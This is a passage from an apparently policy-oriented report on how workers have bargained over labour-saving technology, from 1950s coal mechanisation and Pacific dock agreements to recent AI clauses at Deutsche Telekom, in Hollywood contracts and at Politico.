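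### The European Parliament's estimates

In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, published by the European Parliament's research service, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) studied what new EU rules on algorithmic management might do. They estimated that 42.3% of EU workers are exposed to algorithmic management, broadly defined. To project what would happen without new rules, they assumed that each industry in each country would close half the gap to the three countries where that industry uses it most, which raises the share to 55.5%.

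In their survey data, stress was 6.2 percentage points more common among exposed workers than among similar unexposed workers. They multiply this by the extra exposure to forecast that the share of workers reporting stress would rise from 23.9% to 24.7%, or to 25.5% if countries closed the whole gap. They treat the 6.2 points as an effect of the software, although they acknowledge that data from a single survey can't easily establish cause.

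The study then compared three policies with this baseline. It judged a numerical estimate infeasible and used a scale from small to large.

| Policy | Slowdown in use | Benefit to workers | Cost to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding recommendation to governments | Small | Small | Small |
| Amending existing EU directives | Small, but the largest of the three | Medium to large | Medium to large |
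| New directive on algorithmic management | Small | Medium to large | Medium |

Parliament asked for a new directive in December 2025. The expected slowdown comes from compliance costs, mostly at small firms, and the study doesn't model hold-up or substitution. It also assumes that productivity changes in proportion to use of the software, so a small fall in use automatically means a small loss of productivity. The ratings are informed judgements on a scale so coarse that a binding directive and voluntary guidance get the same rating for their effect on adoption.

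The survey allows a rough check on the predicted benefit to workers. It asked people under algorithmic management whether their employer had a formal procedure for contesting or reviewing its decisions, a protection similar to one the directive would require. Workers with such a procedure had no more trouble getting an hour off than people not managed by software. On the other five measures, including stress and rest between shifts, the procedure made no material difference. A legal right might work better than a company's own procedure, but De Micheli and colleagues still rate the directive's benefit well above what this comparison supports. Their figures also imply that even if a directive removed the entire link between algorithmic management and stress, the share of workers reporting stress would fall by about 3.4 percentage points, from 24.7% to roughly 21%.

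## Earlier bargains over new technology, from coal to the first computers

Unions and employers have already tried some of the arrangements in those models. American miners, dockworkers and printers each accepted labour-saving machines in return for money or security, and Norway, Canada and Australia gave workers rights over new technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Politicians now cite this kind of history when discussing AI. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury as *Fair work in the age of AI* (2025), a minister argued that the Industrial Revolution and the computer age both show that technology alone does not guarantee fair outcomes, and that workers need strong institutions, above all unions.

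None of these cases involved AI, and none had a proper comparison group. They are also a biased sample, because people write histories of famous deals by strong unions, while workplaces that brought in machines without a deal leave fewer records. The cases are useful for their detail on who paid, whom the deals left out, and what happened to the jobs.

### Coal, 1950

By the late 1940s American soft-coal mines were losing customers to oil, and strikes came almost every year. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, decided to encourage mechanisation to reorganise the industry, according to *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024). Machines would cut costs and force marginal mines to close, and the remaining miners would earn more. *The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry* (Price, 2008) cites biographers of Lewis who say he preferred an industry of 200,000 well-paid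 miners to one of 500,000 destitute ones.

The union gave up its opposition to machines. In return, a contract of March 1950 raised pay by 70 cents a day and the operators' payments into the miners' welfare fund from 20 to 30 cents per ton. A second deal, in January 1951, added $1.60 a day. The bargain was unwritten, so historians disagree about which deal it was part of. Price searched the union's journal from early 1951 and found reports of the wage increase and of a rise in union dues from $4 to $10 a month, but no mention of any concession. Most miners therefore had no way of knowing what their leaders had given up.

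Miners who kept their jobs did well for a decade. Their daily wage rose from $14.75 in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor’s Social Contract*, while consumer prices rose by about a fifth. The National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016) puts average output at 6.77 tons per man per day in 1950 and 11.33 in 1958. Dividing the wage by the output gives a wage cost of $2.18 per ton in 1950 and $2.14 in 1958. Coal sold for about the same price in both years, so the higher wages did not cost operators or customers more per ton.

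The welfare fund was the other half of the bargain, and by October 1952 the operators were paying 40 cents a ton into it. Southern Exposure magazine describes how the fund's doctors found paralysed miners who had not left their beds in years and sent them by chartered plane and railway car to the best rehabilitation centres in the country. By the end of 1955 the fund had provided rehabilitation to 97,000 disabled miners, and by mid-1956 it had opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

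Meanwhile the number of miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960. Mechanisation was one cause, but output also fell by a fifth as customers switched to other fuels. If annual output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, the 1960 output would have required about 335,000 miners. By that estimate, lost sales account for roughly a third of the fall in jobs and higher output per miner for the rest. The split is approximate, because without machines coal would presumably have been more expensive and lost even more customers. Tony Boyle, a later president of the union, told senators in 1969 that coal mining would have disappeared without mechanisation.

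It is harder to say how much of the mechanisation came from the bargain. Machines already loaded 35% of underground coal in 1940 and 69% in 1950, before Lewis's concession could have had any effect. The share reached 86% in 1960, which looks like the continuation of an earlier trend. But daily output per man rose by 30% in the 1940s and by 90% in the 1950s. Possible causes of the faster growth include the union's cooperation; the continuous mining machine, which cut and loaded coal in a single operation and which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973) dates to 1948; and strip mining, where each worker produced more than twice as much as underground.

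Most of the harm fell on the miners who lost their jobs. West Virginia lost nearly 71,000 mining jobs between 1950 and 1960, about 60% of the total, and its population fell by 7% while the country's grew by 18.5%. Black miners suffered most, and their share of the state's mining workforce fell from about 12% to under 7%. Price adds that the agreement offered nothing to young people in the coal towns, who found the mines were no longer hiring. Lewis apparently expected the jobs to disappear gradually enough for the region to absorb the losses.

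Then the fund ran short of money. Operators paid into it by the ton, so it lost income when coal sales fell but not when machines replaced miners. On one day in 1960, the fund withdrew health cards from 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year. Miners displaced by machines, who had the best claim to compensation, were therefore among the first to lose it. The fund cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75 in February 1961 and put its hospitals up for sale in 1962.

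Competition from mines outside the national contract also put pressure on the deal. In 1958 commercial operators had to promise that any coal they bought from others came from mines with equally good terms, and from 1964 they owed the fund 80 cents a ton on bought-in coal for which nobody had paid the royalty. Even a national contract couldn't prevent undercutting by mines that hadn't signed it, and today's unions give the same kind of undercutting as a reason for legislation.

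The effect on job quality was mixed too. Coal Heritage's *End of an Era* reports that machines generally made the mines safer, but that large loading machines raised far more dust than hand tools, more than the mines' ventilation was designed to handle, and miners developed black lung. A study that Price cites found no downward trend in deaths per thousand miners after 1950.

### The Pacific docks, 1960

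Dockworkers on the American West Coast had much more to bargain with. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited how employers could use labour. Cargo that arrived on pallets had to touch the dock, come off the pallet and go back on another before it reached the ship. Eight men worked in the hold even when four were enough. Hartman's book *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* traces the change from these restrictive practices to an agreement that raised efficiency.

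Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the ILWU let employers change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring unnecessary men. The agreement ended double handling and cut the minimum number of men in the hold to four. The old limit on the weight of a load remained only where the work was still done by the old methods. In return, the employers' association promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already in the fund. The money would guarantee a weekly minimum of paid hours and pay for early retirement. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 62 on $220 a month, according to TIME's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation*.

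The guarantee covered only "present fully registered" men, and it applied only if new methods reduced their work, not if trade declined. If the fund ran short, the payments would shrink in proportion.

The agreement also guarded against either side going back on its word. It ran until July 1966, and neither side could reopen the mechanisation terms at the annual reviews. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer could try its own number while an arbitrator decided. If the union stopped work in breach of the terms, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, about the daily value of their contributions. The union had sold its ability to hold up investment, as described in the previous section, and could lose money if it tried to use that ability again.

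At first the employers used their new freedom to give men heavier loads without buying many machines. The contract banned speed-up, which it defined as an onerous workload on the individual, but the practice continued. In 1963 the ILWU's president, Harry Bridges, demanded that management mechanise faster. The union filed grievances over the lack of machinery, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered employers to supply more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023). Unions are not always the side that slows adoption, and the dockworkers wanted machines because the alternative was harder work.

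Containers came later and changed much more. Waterfront Action puts the work on a ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 after. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, shows cargo per hour rising by 31% between 1960 and 1965, then reaching 2.4 times the 1960 level in 1970 and 5.6 times in 1977. Employment fell far less than in coal over the decade after the deal:

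| | Coal, 1950–1960 | Pacific docks, 1960–1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Down 20% | Doubled |
| Output per unit of labour | Up 90% per day worked | Up 140% per hour worked |
| Workers | Down 59% | Registered men down 10% |

Productivity rose faster on the docks, so the difference in jobs came mainly from demand. Trade with Asia was growing, and 12% more hours of work were available in 1966 than in 1960. The growth in trade was luck rather than a result of the contract. The guarantee had cost so little by 1966 that the fund had $13 million left, which went on bonuses of $1,200, according to *Mechanization on the Waterfront* (Carlsson and Stallone, 1996).

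Employers also gained from the agreement. In 1965, moving the cargo at 1960 productivity would have taken about 7.5 million more hours, or roughly $40 million at that year's hourly cost. The fund cost them $5 million. This comparison overstates their gain because it leaves out their spending on machinery and attributes every improvement in productivity to the agreement. The men also benefited through ordinary pay. Labour cost per hour rose by 68% in the 1960s, about twice as much as consumer prices.

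The security did not last as well as the pay. The 1966 contract dropped the wage guarantee and put the money into retirement, paying $13,000 to a man who left at 62 after 25 years and penalizing those who stayed on. According to FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a hostile account, 42% of the ILWU's longshoremen voted against it. By 1970 total hours were below the 1960 level and falling. In 1971 the union struck, partly over who would handle containers, and closed the ports for 134 days. It won a guarantee of 36 paid hours a week, to be financed by a charge of one dollar a ton on certain container cargo. By 1977 total hours had fallen to half their 1960 level, and the guarantee mattered much more than it had in the first agreement.

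The first guarantee covered only fully registered men. It left out the "B men", a lower tier of registered dockworkers outside the union, and the casuals below them. According to FoundSF, these men did most of the work in the hold, where the speed-up was worst.

Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director, who took part in the negotiations, thought that without the union's voluntary changes adoption would have been slower and caused more stoppages. He compared the Pacific ports with the Atlantic and Gulf ports, where a different union resisted for longer and the number of dockworkers still fell by 35% between 1960 and 1970. This suggests that resistance did not save jobs. But the Pacific ports also had the Asian trade, so the agreement can't explain all of the difference between the coasts.

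### New York's printers, 1974

Newspaper printers in New York held out for about a decade before they made a deal. In the mid-1960s Dorothy Schiff, publisher of the *New York Post*, installed a computer that prepared copy for typesetting. In theory it was ten times as fast as a skilled operator on a Linotype, the machine that cast lines of type in hot metal. The printers' union refused to operate it without a share of the savings, according to TIME's *A Concession to Dolly*. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the union wanted half of the wages saved and that Schiff gave up the computer.

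This is among the clearest historical cases of hold-up. Giving up half of the wages saved might not have left the *Post* enough to pay for the computer, whereas sharing only what remained after the computer's cost would have left room for a deal. Schiff also said the paper was financially shaky, so she might have refused to pay anything.

By 1974 the printers' position was weaker. When they struck the *Daily News* in May, it could print two million papers a day without them, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Even so, the same article reports that in July their leader, Bertram Powers, won job guarantees for 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *New York Times*. The contract ran for eleven years, but the guarantees lasted for life. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reports that the newspapers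 got the right to automate typesetting completely and that members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41.

Publishers had just learned that they could print without the printers. They probably still paid for a guarantee because a peaceful conversion was worth a lot to a daily paper and many of the men were close to retirement. The guarantee cost publishers the wages of people they no longer needed, and that cost shrank each year. The *Times* set its last issue on Linotypes on 2 July 1978, four years after the agreement.

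The guarantee protected people who already had jobs, but not the trade, which needed few new recruits once the computers arrived. TIME predicted that the contract would radically shrink the union. The promise of lifetime employment also did not protect job quality. In History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, Helen Zalph, who worked in the *Daily News* printing division, says that she and her colleagues lost their control over production and much of their pride in it, and that many ended up working alone in small offices. This is one person's account of one newspaper.

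Printers elsewhere watched what the New York union did, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). Some newspapers in other cities had already broken their unions, and others had moved to early electronic typesetting without such a fight. Printers at these papers got the same technology, some of them sooner, and often without the guarantee. The union's strength therefore affected when the computers came and what the printers got in return, but it did not keep the computers out.

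### Legal rights in Norway, Canada and Australia

The three American bargains each depended on a union strong enough to negotiate it. Norway, Canada and Australia each tried to give workers a general right to some say over new technology.

The Norwegian iron and metal workers' union, the country's largest, ran its own research project on planning methods in the early 1970s. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without employers. In 1975 the main union confederation, LO, and the employers' federation signed a national agreement on computer systems. In *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, a New Zealand press report, Kristen Nygaard explains that such agreements gave workers the right to information about new systems, to retraining, and to take part in developing the systems. Workers could elect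 a shop steward specifically for computer systems.

The Working Environment Act of 1977 put similar rights into law. Under section 12, employers had to inform workers and their representatives about the systems used to plan and carry out the work, train them to understand those systems, and let them take part in designing them. Employers were also to avoid monotonous work and work at a machine-set pace that workers couldn't vary. Few of today's laws on workplace AI go as far in limiting machine-set pace, and the 1977 act applied to every kind of machine.

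Norwegian workers did not have to give up anything specific in return, and employers kept the final decision on what to buy. Employers mostly gave up time, for meetings, training and the shop stewards' duties. The rights survive in the agreement between LO and Virke (2023), the employers' organisation for commerce and services, which contains a framework agreement on "technological development and computer based systems" for 2022 to 2025. The framework agreement covers a kind of change rather than specific machines, which helps to explain why it has lasted since the days of mainframes. Its survival does not show whether it affected Norwegian jobs, pay or output, and a right to take part in design does little in a workplace where nobody has the time or knowledge to use it.

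Canada's rules on technological change at work came out of a railway dispute. Diesel locomotives could travel further without stopping than steam engines, so in 1964 Canadian National Railways planned to run its trains straight through two small towns where crews had always changed over. Crews booked off sick in protest. Samuel Freedman, the judge who led the inquiry into the dispute, recommended that employers should have to wait until the next round of bargaining to make any change whose effects an arbitrator found to be major. Parliament took a different approach in the new Labour Code, which received royal assent on 7 July 1972, according to *The Problem Posed by Technological Change to Industrial Relations*, Mitchell's article comparing the Code with Freedman's recommendations.

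The Code's procedure still exists, and it works like this:

1. An employer with a union contract plans a technological change that is likely to affect the conditions or job security of a significant number of the workers under that contract.
2. It must notify the union in advance, originally 90 days before the change and now 120.
3. The union may ask the labour board for permission to reopen bargaining in the middle of the contract.
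4. If the board agrees, the employer can't go ahead until the two sides settle or the union gains the right to strike.

On paper this is one of the strongest technology rights outside Germany. Unions have seldom used it, and the exemptions largely explain why. An employer is exempt if it gave notice of its plans before signing the contract, which it can do during ordinary bargaining. It is also exempt if the contract has its own way of settling such changes or provides certain kinds of help for affected workers. The law may therefore have had some influence even where unions never used it, because employers agreed to such clauses to escape it. In other contracts, unions may have traded the right away for higher pay.

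The right also covers only unionised workers in industries under federal jurisdiction. The railways, one of these industries, show that a procedure can guarantee little. *Employment Security and Job Loss* (Ehrlich, 2003) follows the national railways from 1956 to 1995, when employment security coexisted with heavy job losses. Canadian unions, including Unifor (2026), the largest private-sector union, are now pressing for changes to the Code.

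**Australia** relied on awards, which set binding minimum terms for an industry or occupation. ITCILO's *Termination, Change and Redundancy Case* notes that the national arbitration commission decided the case of that name on 2 August 1984, citing international labour standards among its reasons. The decision produced a standard clause for awards. The commission's successor, the Australian Industrial Relations Commission, later summarised the clause as covering consultation on organisational change, notice of dismissal and severance pay. Severance pay ranged from four weeks' wages after one year's service to eight weeks after four years, and the smallest employers were exempt.

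Less than three weeks later, unions also won in the High Court. In *Federated Clerks Union of Australia v Victorian Employers Federation*, a majority upheld a clause in a Victorian award that required employers to notify the clerks' union of technological change and consult it. Employers could no longer argue that new technology was a matter for managers alone and that an award could not regulate it.

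Awards protected workers whether or not they belonged to a union, so the Australian rules reached many people whom a Canadian-style right would have missed. They were also weaker because, like the duty Australian employers have today, they applied only after a "definite decision", when the main question was already settled. In a case described in Mondaq's *Getting practical about workplace consultation*, the software company Ventyx had apparently decided by 3 June 2013 that an employee's job would probably go. It first spoke to him about it on 1 July, gave him one day to respond, and made him redundant on 2 July. The first ruling went against the company, but an appeal bench took a more relaxed view of what consultation required.

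### How far the comparison with AI holds

The earlier technologies differ from AI in ways that matter for bargaining. The Norwegian figure in the table is the sum of the 2019 shares of employees in each union group, as listed on worker-participation.eu.

| Technology | Union strength | Speed | Machine or software | Could the work move? | Could both sides see the savings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
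| Coal machinery | Most of the industry under one union | Share of underground coal loaded by machine: 35% in 1940, 86% in 1960 | One-off purchases | No, but customers could buy non-union coal or oil | Yes, in tons per day |
| Cargo machinery and containers | All registered men on the coast | Container tonnage up about 18-fold in ten years | One-off purchases, in many steps | To other coasts, at a cost | Yes, in tons per hour |
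| Computerised typesetting | Strong enough to stop one paper's computer | Four years from deal to last Linotype issue | Mostly one-off purchases | Hard for a daily newspaper | Yes, in lines set and wages saved |
| Computers in Norway and Australia | About half of employees | Decades | Systems with occasional updates | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Workplace AI | 5.9% of US private-sector workers outside construction | New models every few months | Mostly rented and constantly updated | Easily, for phone and screen work | In call centres fairly well, elsewhere often not |

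The difference in union strength is probably the most important. Miners, dockworkers and printers could each stop, at least for a while, something that employers badly wanted, and they traded that power for concessions. Most people who work alongside AI have no similar power, although some unions, such as those of Hollywood's writers and actors, have won contracts on AI. For the phone worker at the electricity company, the nearest precedent may be the *Daily News* strike of May 1974. If a chatbot can already take most of the calls, a walkout mainly shows the company how well it copes without the phone workers. Workers would do better to bargain before the system works, while its developers still need their help.

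Employers can also move work more easily now. A coal mine can't move, and shipping companies could not shift work between Pacific ports to get better terms, because one contract covered the whole coast. The electricity company can send its calls to another state or country within weeks. Even work that can't be moved faces competition, since coal customers could buy from mines outside the contract, but the problem is much worse for call centres.

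Measuring the savings looks harder for AI than it was for coal, though this depends on the job. Operators paid the miners' fund by the ton because tons were easy to count. Call centres can also count their output. Taobao's system recorded which chats the AI resolved, so a union and an employer could in principle agree on a payment for each one. This would not work for an office worker who drafts reports with AI, because nobody knows how long the reports would have taken without it. The coal fund is also a warning about the design of such payments, because a levy on output brings in less when sales fall, which may be just when displaced workers need the money.

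Constant software updates are a problem for some of the precedents but not all. The Canadian and Australian rules are designed for an identifiable change with a date, such as a diesel locomotive running through a town. If the electricity company rents its call-scoring software and the supplier improves it every month, the company may never make a "definite decision" about a major change, even though after two years the system may do something quite different from what staff first heard about. The dockworkers' contract is better suited to gradual change because it gave employers a general right to use labour-saving devices and set out how the two sides would settle each staffing dispute while work continued. Containers carried only about half a million tons in 1960, so most of the machines that mattered arrived after the two sides signed the contract. A contract on AI could set up a similar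 procedure if both sides trusted the arbitrator and the arbitrator could understand the software.

The cases resemble AI most closely in the way they divided workers. Each contract protected people who already had jobs, especially those with the longest service. Employers could afford this because the protected group shrank every year. The people who lost out were B men, casuals, displaced miners with no health card and young people who could not find anyone hiring. The same may happen with AI, as the OECD's 2026 surveys found that the risk to jobs looked greater for people early in their careers. A job guarantee for a call centre's present staff would look like a success in a study of those staff alone, even if the centre never hired again.

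The contrast between coal and the docks is also relevant to AI. Both unions accepted machines and both industries became far more productive, but the number of jobs depended largely on whether customers wanted more of the product. Trade was growing as cargo handling got cheaper, whereas the market for coal shrank even as coal got cheaper. An agreement or a law can decide who gets compensation and when, but it has much less influence over demand. For most AI-assisted work, nobody yet knows how much more customers will buy as it gets cheaper.

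The three contracts contain almost nothing about monitoring. They concern jobs, pay and pace, and their closest provision to a rule on algorithmic management is the dockworkers' ban on speed-up, which employers evaded for years by increasing the loads. No machine on the docks scored each man's work and sent the result to his supervisor. For phone workers whose calls are scored, the best precedent from this period is the power over monitoring devices that German works councils gained in 1972.

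## Case studies of agreements on AI

German works councils have used that 1972 power to negotiate some of the most detailed agreements on AI. American unions have no such right, and Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike to win their AI clauses. These agreements are a closer guide to what AI laws might do than the deals over coal and cargo, because they concern AI. But most of what researchers know about them comes from the people who negotiated them.

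### Deutsche Telekom

Deutsche Telekom has more than 90,000 employees in Germany, and nearly 80% of its workforce is unionised. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) draws on an analysis of its company agreements and interviews with members of its group works council, which represents employees across the whole company. In October 2022 the council and management signed an "AI Manifesto". Under it, management must tell employees when they are dealing with a learning machine, only people may draw conclusions that significantly affect an employee's position, and AI may not analyse or influence employees' emotions.

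The council also rates each planned system on a five-level scale of potential harm to employees. Level 1 systems need no extra rules. At level 2, management has to assess the risks and explain the system. Levels 3 and 4 include sensors that register employees' behavior, and the council either reviews these systems in advance or refuses them. Level 5 covers tools that could be used to monitor performance in ways that affect pay. The council rejects these tools unless an evaluation rules out that use.

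The council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new tool, which took too long once AI started changing quickly. Now a general agreement sets rules for all IT systems, and the two sides negotiate only over systems that need an exception. The agreement also covers modifications, so it suits constant software updates better than Canada's and Australia's older rules. Management also gets most approvals sooner. Council members said they had rarely needed their veto, and when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. The interviews don't show whether management has stopped proposing tools that the council would reject or the council accepts nearly everything.

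Other agreements matter more in Telekom's call centres. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a paper for the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), report that the company may collect performance data only for groups of at least five people. Employees can see their own figures and choose whether to show them to their team leader, who may not ask to see them. The agreements also regulate when and for how long team leaders may listen to calls. Under these rules, the phone worker at the electricity company might still have a score, but her supervisor would see it only if she chose to show him.

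The council has had less influence over the number of jobs. A 2010 agreement commits Telekom to use automation first to reduce subcontracting, and to retrain its own staff for new work, but automation has still cut jobs. Subcontractors' workers also lose work first under the agreement, much as the dockworkers' guarantee left out the B men. Haipeter and colleagues add that the council sometimes can't tell which tasks AI has taken over, because the software fills people's time with other work.

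The works councillors who negotiated the agreements at Telekom thought these had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about the AI they used. A year after signing the manifesto, both sides were still learning how to apply it.

### Other German councils

Works councils with the same legal powers have achieved quite different results. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works council initiatives at three German information and communications technology companies to find out what allows workers to influence AI. Haipeter and colleagues compare Telekom with IBM Germany and Siemens, which differ widely.

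IBM's council signed a framework agreement on AI in 2020. It forbids AI from making personnel decisions without human oversight, but permits low-risk uses such as training recommendations that only the employee and a direct supervisor can see. Uses in between, such as career planning, need more oversight or negotiation. An ethics council that includes employee representatives reviews applications and can correct their recommendations. The agreement has not fully settled which software counts as AI.

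By 2023, Siemens' works council had secured guidelines on data protection and basic ethics, and "AI cards" that describe what each application does and how it might affect jobs. It had no general agreement on AI, and it was reacting to tools after the company had introduced them.

Some councils have won strict rules on a single system. After a dispute went to an arbitration board, the council at Amazon's Alexa business agreed a rule in 2020 barring the company from using algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss people. Doellgast and colleagues also cite a logistics company whose council stopped management from using new software to cut jobs or raise targets. That council then had no ongoing role in running the system, because management knew so much more about it.

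The law gave management a reason to negotiate with all these councils, so it can't explain why some got more than others. Telekom's council had a heavily unionised workforce, a tradition of cooperation dating from the company's years in public ownership, and its own committee of IT specialists. Haipeter and colleagues also think councils have much more influence where a company develops AI itself than where it buys from a supplier. The electricity company rents its software, so its council would be in a weaker position.

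Telekom is also far from typical. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 440 German companies in 2025 and interviewed works council members at 233 of them. About half of the councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% had a say at the planning stage. Just 17% had used the right to an outside AI expert that the 2021 reform strengthened. The number reporting an agreement specifically on AI rose from four in 2024 to 31 in 2025, or about 13%. The survey excluded firms without a council or with fewer than 50 employees, so the share among all German firms must be lower.

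The same survey shows that works councils don't prevent job cuts. Among companies that said AI had made them more productive, 40% of managers said they had used the gains partly to reduce staff, and 47% said they had used them to reduce work intensity.

### Consent and payment in Hollywood

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, struck for 148 days, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for 118. AI was a major issue in both strikes. Under the writers' 2023 contract, AI can't write or rewrite scripts. Its output can't count as source material, so a studio can't give a writer an AI draft and pay the lower rate for adapting an existing work. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers and can't require writers to use AI.

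The actors' 2023 contract requires a studio to give notice and get a performer's informed written consent to use a digital replica, an AI-generated copy of the performer's voice or likeness. The studio must also pay as much for the replica as for a live performance, which removes much of the saving that would make it prefer the replica. The union won less on synthetic performers, which are characters that AI creates from scratch. Studios only have to bargain with the union if they want to generate these characters by training AI on their film libraries.

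No AI law forced the studios to accept these terms. According to union leaders, the studios "made zero movement on AI" until the strike began. The actors also bargained early enough that AI could not yet replace them on screen. Voice cloning was already good enough to replace some voice actors, and the union's dispute with video game companies has been harder. The union called a strike in July 2024, and by March 2025 the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 points, leaving only generative AI unresolved.

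Other unions have borrowed from these contracts. The Writers Guild of Canada modelled its 2024 clauses on the American writers' terms, and in February 2025 German actors won rules on consent to digital replicas and fair pay for AI-generated scenes. SAG-AFTRA went further in its agreement with Ethovox, an AI voice company that voice actors own and run. Ethovox must share revenue with the performers for as long as it uses the model trained on their recordings.

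### Four kinds of clause

American contracts now contain four main kinds of AI clause, which protect workers to very different degrees. Doellgast and colleagues describe all the examples in the table.

| Clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and bargaining | ZeniMax, a Microsoft video game company, must tell the union when AI may affect its members' work, and bargain over the effects if asked (2023) | Usually introduce the tool once it has bargained |
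| Consent | Film and television crews can refuse to have their image scanned (2024) | Ask someone else |
| Payment | Studios pay the same for a replica as for a performance (2023) | Use the replica at the full price |
| Job security | Ziff Davis, an online publisher, can't lay off editorial staff because of generative AI (2024); East and Gulf Coast ports must assign a worker to each additional autonomous crane (2025) | Stop hiring, or lay people off for another stated reason |

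Job security clauses, which look strongest, can still be weak if they depend on the employer's stated reason for a layoff. A ban on layoffs "due to AI" has this weakness, as does California's new layoff notice. The dockworkers' clause avoids it by specifying the number of workers per crane, which anyone can check.

A small group of workers won such a clause at Ziff Davis. The company's 62 unionised editorial workers run sites such as PCMag and Mashable, and 92% of them pledged to strike on Amazon's Prime Day, a big sales event for publishers that review products. They reached a deal four days before the deadline. By November 2024 there had been no disputes over the AI rules, which could mean that the company was complying or that nothing had yet tested them.

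The president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, said in July 2026 that between 85 and 90 of its contracts had explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The wording of such clauses matters more than their number. Axios describes the ZeniMax contract as requiring AI to support workers and not replace them, but the contract's text commits the company to uses of AI that "augment human ingenuity and capacities". A breach of that commitment would be much harder to prove than a breach of a ban on layoffs.

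### Politico's journalists enforce a notice clause

The best-documented case of a union invoking an AI clause is at the American political news company Politico. Its journalists' first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used for newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

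Politico launched two tools without following these rules, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage, with no human editing. The other generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers, citing the journalists' articles, also without editorial review. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract in both cases, and found factual errors in the tools' output.

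After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The details of the ruling come from the union that won, and the trade-press report by Ponsford (2025), *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, also relies on the union's account.

The clause gave the journalists a right to notice and bargaining, but not a veto. The union got the tools withdrawn because Politico had broken the contract and then had to negotiate a remedy. If Politico had given 60 days' notice, bargained and put an editor in charge of the output, it could probably have kept both tools. The ruling came 15 months after the first grievances, but the union had a lawyer, an arbitrator and a reason to pursue the case. Under a law like California's SB 947, a worker without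 a union would depend on the Labor Commissioner to take up the case.

### The ILO's three conditions

Doellgast and colleagues compared negotiations over AI in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa. They conclude that unions and works councils do best under three conditions:

- **Limits on exit.** Employers can't easily escape their obligations to staff by outsourcing, moving or cutting jobs, for example because a job security agreement or industry-wide standards prevent it.
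- **Collective voice.** Workers have rights to bargain or share in decisions, or are organised well enough to insist on it.
- **Inclusive solidarity.** Stronger groups of workers also fight for weaker ones, such as subcontractors' staff.

In their view, collective voice and limits on exit matter most for protecting jobs, while voice and solidarity matter most for restraining algorithmic management. Kenya's content moderators, who screen online material for contractors of the big technology companies, had little collective voice and few limits on exit to protect them. They allied with an established communications union but had no collective agreement when the paper appeared.

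The law was decisive in some of the cases. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* compares a Norwegian telecoms company with a similar one in Germany. At the Norwegian company, the union complained to the data protection authority about video monitoring in call centres, and the authority found that it violated employees' privacy. Management then returned to cooperative talks, and a joint taskforce restricted the use of speech analytics to identify individuals' performance. Swedish employers must negotiate before any significant change to working conditions. At the mining company Boliden, local agreements let a wifi system locate workers only by anonymous number, and in an emergency a union representative has to enter a password before anyone can see who the workers are.

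A South Korean case fits the three conditions less well. In December 2023 KB Bank said it would end its contracts with two call-centre contractors, and 240 workers would have lost their jobs. Their union blamed chatbots, which it said had reduced customer calls by 30%. The workers had almost no protection from limits on exit, since the bank could drop the contractors that employed them. They set up a protest tent outside the bank and won support from politicians, the press and the union of the bank's own staff. The bank kept the contracts. The workers won through solidarity and publicity, and other call-centre workers who lose work to chatbots may not get the same publicity.

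The secretary general of the union federation at the Japanese retail group AEON says that AI causes no job losses there in principle, and that displaced checkout staff move into online order picking and customer service. AEON's unions have also negotiated pay rises to share the productivity gains, which no new AI law requires. Japan's labour shortage may explain these outcomes as much as the unions do, because a company that struggles to recruit has its own reasons to keep staff and pay them more.

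In these cases, workers gained influence through a well-timed strike threat, a privacy complaint or a breach of a notice clause, but the cases can't show how often this happens. Doellgast and colleagues found them through conferences and recommendations from contacts, which favours unions with a success to report, and most of their 19 interviews were with worker representatives. The three conditions also come from Doellgast's earlier book on telecoms, so the paper illustrates the theory more than it tests it. A test would also need workplaces that met the conditions but where workers still failed to gain influence.

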